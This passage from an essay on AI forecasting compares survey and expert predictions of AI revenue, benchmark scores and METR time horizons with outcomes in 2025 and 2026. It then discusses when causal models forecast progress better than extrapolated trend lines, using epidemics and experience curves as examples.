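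Survey respondents forecast that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be only about half the actual $30 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only about $19 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

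In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than the rest. Cotra, who came third, writes on Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Predictions that attract attention may be less accurate than those in surveys. *2025 in AI predictions* found that notable public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, and notes that people who expect impressive results are more likely to make such predictions. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* also ran too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, although revenue was slightly ahead. The scenario places the transition from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, but at the slower pace it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

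In 2026 the forecasts were too low instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, that asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

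The experts' number implies a doubling time of about seven months, so they were in effect extending the older, slower trend. They expected a much sharper slowdown in later years. Their median date for a time horizon of eight hours was 2030, which implies only one and a quarter doublings in the three or four years after 2026. The superforecasters' median was 2028. Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so the combined path may not match any single expert's forecast.

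Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct such an error by the right amount. In January Cotra forecast that the record at 50% success would end the year at 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it being under about 40. In March Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours in September, the top of the January range. If the record kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 70 hours by the end of the year, so the first forecast was too low and the second was probably somewhat too high.

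Cotra had also made ten predictions about specific achievements, and scored them in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). They covered five fields, each with a task that Cotra thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. If those odds were right, AI would do about five of the ten by the end of the year. By 13 August it had clearly or arguably done four, including getting a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. The list may make AI look more capable than it is, because Cotra partly chose tasks that were easy to specify.

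### When does a causal model beat a line on a chart?

A causal model predicts a trend from the things that drive it. In an epidemic, such a model can predict a limit to growth that isn't visible in early case numbers. If each infected person infects two others when nobody is immune, new infections start to fall once half the population is immune. An epidemiologist can calculate this in the first weeks, while growth in cases still looks exponential.

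A causal model forecasts no better than a trend line as long as its inputs keep growing at a steady rate. Wright's law forecasts costs from total production, while Farmer and Lafond's method forecasts them from time alone. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that their errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size.

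This is to be expected if production grows exponentially. Suppose production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%. Both methods then predict that costs will fall 20% every two years. They disagree only if growth in production changes. If production starts to double every four years, the trend line still predicts a fall of 59% over eight years, while Wright's law predicts 36%.

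The AI Futures Project applied the same reasoning to its own scenario. Its stretched dates of late 2027 to mid-2029 assumed that the inputs to AI would keep growing as before. The group expected training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, so it moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It has since moved its forecasts earlier, after seeing evidence that AI was speeding up research.

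Causal arguments about AI have a mixed record over short periods. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt reviewed reasons that had seemed good for expecting very fast progress that year, mainly that companies would scale up reinforcement learning and get very large training runs to work. If they had been right, time horizons might have reached eight hours by then. GPT-5's time horizon was just over two hours, much closer to what Wildeford had predicted by extending the trend. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the limits of reinforcement learning would slow progress, but that slowdown had not appeared by December 2026, so extending the trend had again been more accurate.

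The mechanisms in both arguments were real. But extra reinforcement learning achieved less in a few months than predicted in the first argument, and better pretraining may have offset the slowdown predicted in the second. A forecast that omits one important input can be wrong even if it is right about all the others.

A causal model should predict AI progress better than an extrapolated trend line when forecasters can estimate how much an input is about to change, they know how strongly progress responds to it, and no substitute for it is likely. A halt in the supply of advanced chips would nearly meet these conditions, but a shortage of one kind of training data would not, because developers have already found ways around such shortages.

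Without a change of that kind, a trend line is a reasonable guide for the next several months and perhaps for a year or two. The faster trend in AI is only about two years old, so if AI behaves like the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, uncertainty about the trend's slope will matter as much to a forecast for late 2028 as all the shocks between now and then. Forecasts that go further need an explicit account of how chips, money, methods and AI's own contribution to research will grow.
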